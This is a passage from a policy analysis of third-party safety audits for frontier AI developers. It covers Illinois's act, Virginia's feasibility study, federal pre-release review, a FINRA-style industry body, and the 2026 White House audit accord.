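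The developer therefore writes much of the standard that its auditor will apply. If a company promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists before each release and stops after three, it has broken its framework and the state can fine it. A rival that promised only "appropriate outside testing" could pass with a two-day review, so the law gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

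Publication partly counters this, because customers and journalists can compare the frameworks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois could do more by adopting minimum requirements as testing methods improve, starting with ones that are easy to check, such as a minimum amount of time for outside testers to work with a finished model.

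The auditor's job may still go beyond comparing promises with records. The same part of the law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with this ban would have to judge whether enough evidence supports a claim such as "the risk is very low". Such an audit could resemble METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports more than an ISO certification.

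**Access and secrecy.** The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary", including the full text of documents the developer published with redactions. The law does not say whether this includes direct access to a model's weights, and developers and auditors may well disagree. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but make the auditor's work hard to inspect later. California expects registered auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years. An auditor who did one job for both states could have trouble obeying both the developer and the law, unless the developer stored the auditor's files securely on site.

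Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. But the law gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access only to the redacted report. They would have to trust the company that each redaction was necessary, or sue. Letting one official with a security clearance read the full report would solve this at little risk.

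**Penalties.** The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an audit with moderate assurance, so the fine for skipping the first audit might be less than the cost of a good one. Bad publicity would probably deter large companies more. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so a customer who relied on a false statement cannot use the act to claim compensation.

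Other parts of the act could help auditors find what a company has left out, such as a model missing from the list they receive. Every large developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months. Employees who assess or manage serious safety incidents can report dangers to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois will also require a large developer to file a statement before it operates a frontier model in the state, and a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it won't decide whether their owners are acceptable.

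An Illinois hospital that uses a note-taking tool built on a frontier model could read the published audit to help judge the company behind the model, but it would learn nothing about errors in patients' notes. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tool that harmed one patient in each of 500 hospitals would fall outside that definition.

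### Virginia's study

Virginia is the third state in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Its bill originally went further than California's law. According to VPAP's *Information Tech. Agency; artificial intelligence, independent verification organizations* (2026), a state agency would have licensed verifiers with the help of a safety board. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead ordered a study of whether such a scheme is feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

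The commission had to consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and how much a scheme would cost. It had to study licensing only if it favoured a scheme. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators in all three states, wrote that the commission would recommend licensing legislation, which overstates what the act requires. Still, a study costs little, and Virginia can learn from California's mistakes before it sets up its own agency.

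### Federal review before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that expanded federal agencies' oversight of advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order calls for developers to provide a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order focuses on cybersecurity, and participation is voluntary.

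A month is longer than Apollo or SecureBio had with OpenAI's latest models. In that time, a government team could probably run a good set of hacking tests and repeat some of them after the developer fixed problems. It wouldn't have time for anything like METR's eleven-week study of how Anthropic works. Ninety days would have allowed a much more thorough examination, but that is a long wait when a rival may release a better model in the meantime.

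The framework for these reviews was still secret three months later. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish it. They described a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems.

The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish which dangers it tests for, who decides and how a company can appeal. ARI's earlier complaint that the administration blocks releases on unspecified criteria is much harder to answer while the framework is secret. The review also isn't really voluntary if a company risks its release by refusing.

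Congress could replace this arrangement with public rules. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes a section on audits. Its definition of AI includes any system that learns from data and improves, which would cover a fracture detector, but narrower terms elsewhere in the text determine how many companies would need an audit. The draft has no legal force, and Newsom and OpenAI were both still calling for national rules when California's laws passed in September.

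### An industry body like FINRA

After Hassabis made his proposal, AI companies held talks about an industry body. FINRA is an appealing model because it combines the industry's knowledge with powers that a trade association doesn't have. Nearly every American firm that sells shares to the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

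A body modeled on FINRA would answer two of the hardest questions about testers, who chooses them and what they can see, better than either state law does. A brokerage can't choose a lenient examiner, because FINRA sends its own, and it can't bargain over access, because it must hand over the records FINRA demands. An AI body with the same powers could also keep permanent staff who learn how each company works, so a new team wouldn't have to start from nothing with every model.

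The comparison with FINRA is weaker on who writes the rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms of very different sizes, and smaller firms often object to rules that suit the largest. There are only a few frontier developers, so they could more easily agree on rules that keep newcomers out, and Hassabis runs one of them. Unless a government regulator with its own technical staff could reject such rules, the body would amount to the developers jointly assessing themselves.

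FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage repeatedly but did not uncover his fraud, partly because he ran it through an investment-advice business they did not regulate. An AI body with authority only over products on sale could similarly miss problems in models that companies keep for their own use.

Creating a FINRA for AI would almost certainly take an act of Congress, since companies can't expel a rival from the market by agreement. They could start a voluntary version sooner, but the most careless developer would be the least likely to join.

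### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers, because the audits are of two kinds:

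- internal controls on how the company builds and uses AI
- an internal team that checks the safety of its models
- an external auditor that does the same
- oversight by the company's board

Only one of the four layers involves an outsider. The others are still worth having, since an external auditor can do little with a company that keeps poor records and has nobody in charge of safety.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies (see also The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company agreed to have its internal team and external auditor in place by the end of the year. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by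 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

| Date | Accord | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal teams and outside auditors in place | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Illinois's act takes effect, and large developers must file ownership statements |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls due | |
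| 1 January 2028 | | Yearly audits begin in Illinois; California's criteria for verifiers are due |
| 1 January 2029 | | California's auditors must register |

Speed is the best argument for the accord. If the companies keep to the schedule, outside auditors will start work a year before Illinois requires any. A voluntary arrangement is also easier to change than a law, which helps while nobody is sure how to audit a frontier developer. The accord applies nationwide, whereas a company could otherwise face a different audit in every state. Defense One described the June order as an attempt to foster innovation while addressing fears about AI and cybersecurity, and the administration's preference for pledges over state laws fits that aim.

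Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, Open Magazine reports. He also stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. Honest audits could also reduce that confidence, and the companies could show that they accept this by promising now to publish the auditors' main conclusions, whatever they are.

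Critics can object that the companies still control much of the process, since they hire the auditors and, as Faisal notes, face no penalty for missing a deadline. Schellman's chief executive, whose firm sells such audits, complains that the accord does not define independence. State laws go further on independence. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and California will bar registered auditors from evaluating their own work.

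That second rule matters because the companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. A newly hired auditor would be an obvious source of help in applying those standards, and might then spend the following year auditing controls it had advised on.

The companies could fix several other weaknesses in their contracts without waiting for the government. They could appoint auditors for three years, so that an auditor would have less to fear from writing a harsh report in the first year. The contract could also let the auditor choose which models to examine, including those in internal use, and say publicly if the company refused. If a company rejected all of these terms, its customers could take that into account when judging the audit.

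Illinois's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect in January 2027, a year before its audits begin. The attorney general could then seek a fine if a large developer misrepresented what its auditor had found about such a risk, although breaking the accord itself carries no fine.

The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, Open Magazine reports. This could appeal to developers because Illinois lets a company satisfy the state's act by following federal rules instead, if those rules are substantially equivalent and require independent audits. The voluntary accord almost certainly doesn't qualify, but a binding version with real audit requirements might, which would spare companies from preparing for two audits of the same safety work. Congress could also override Illinois's law, and companies would then have to meet only the federal rules, even if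 those required very little.
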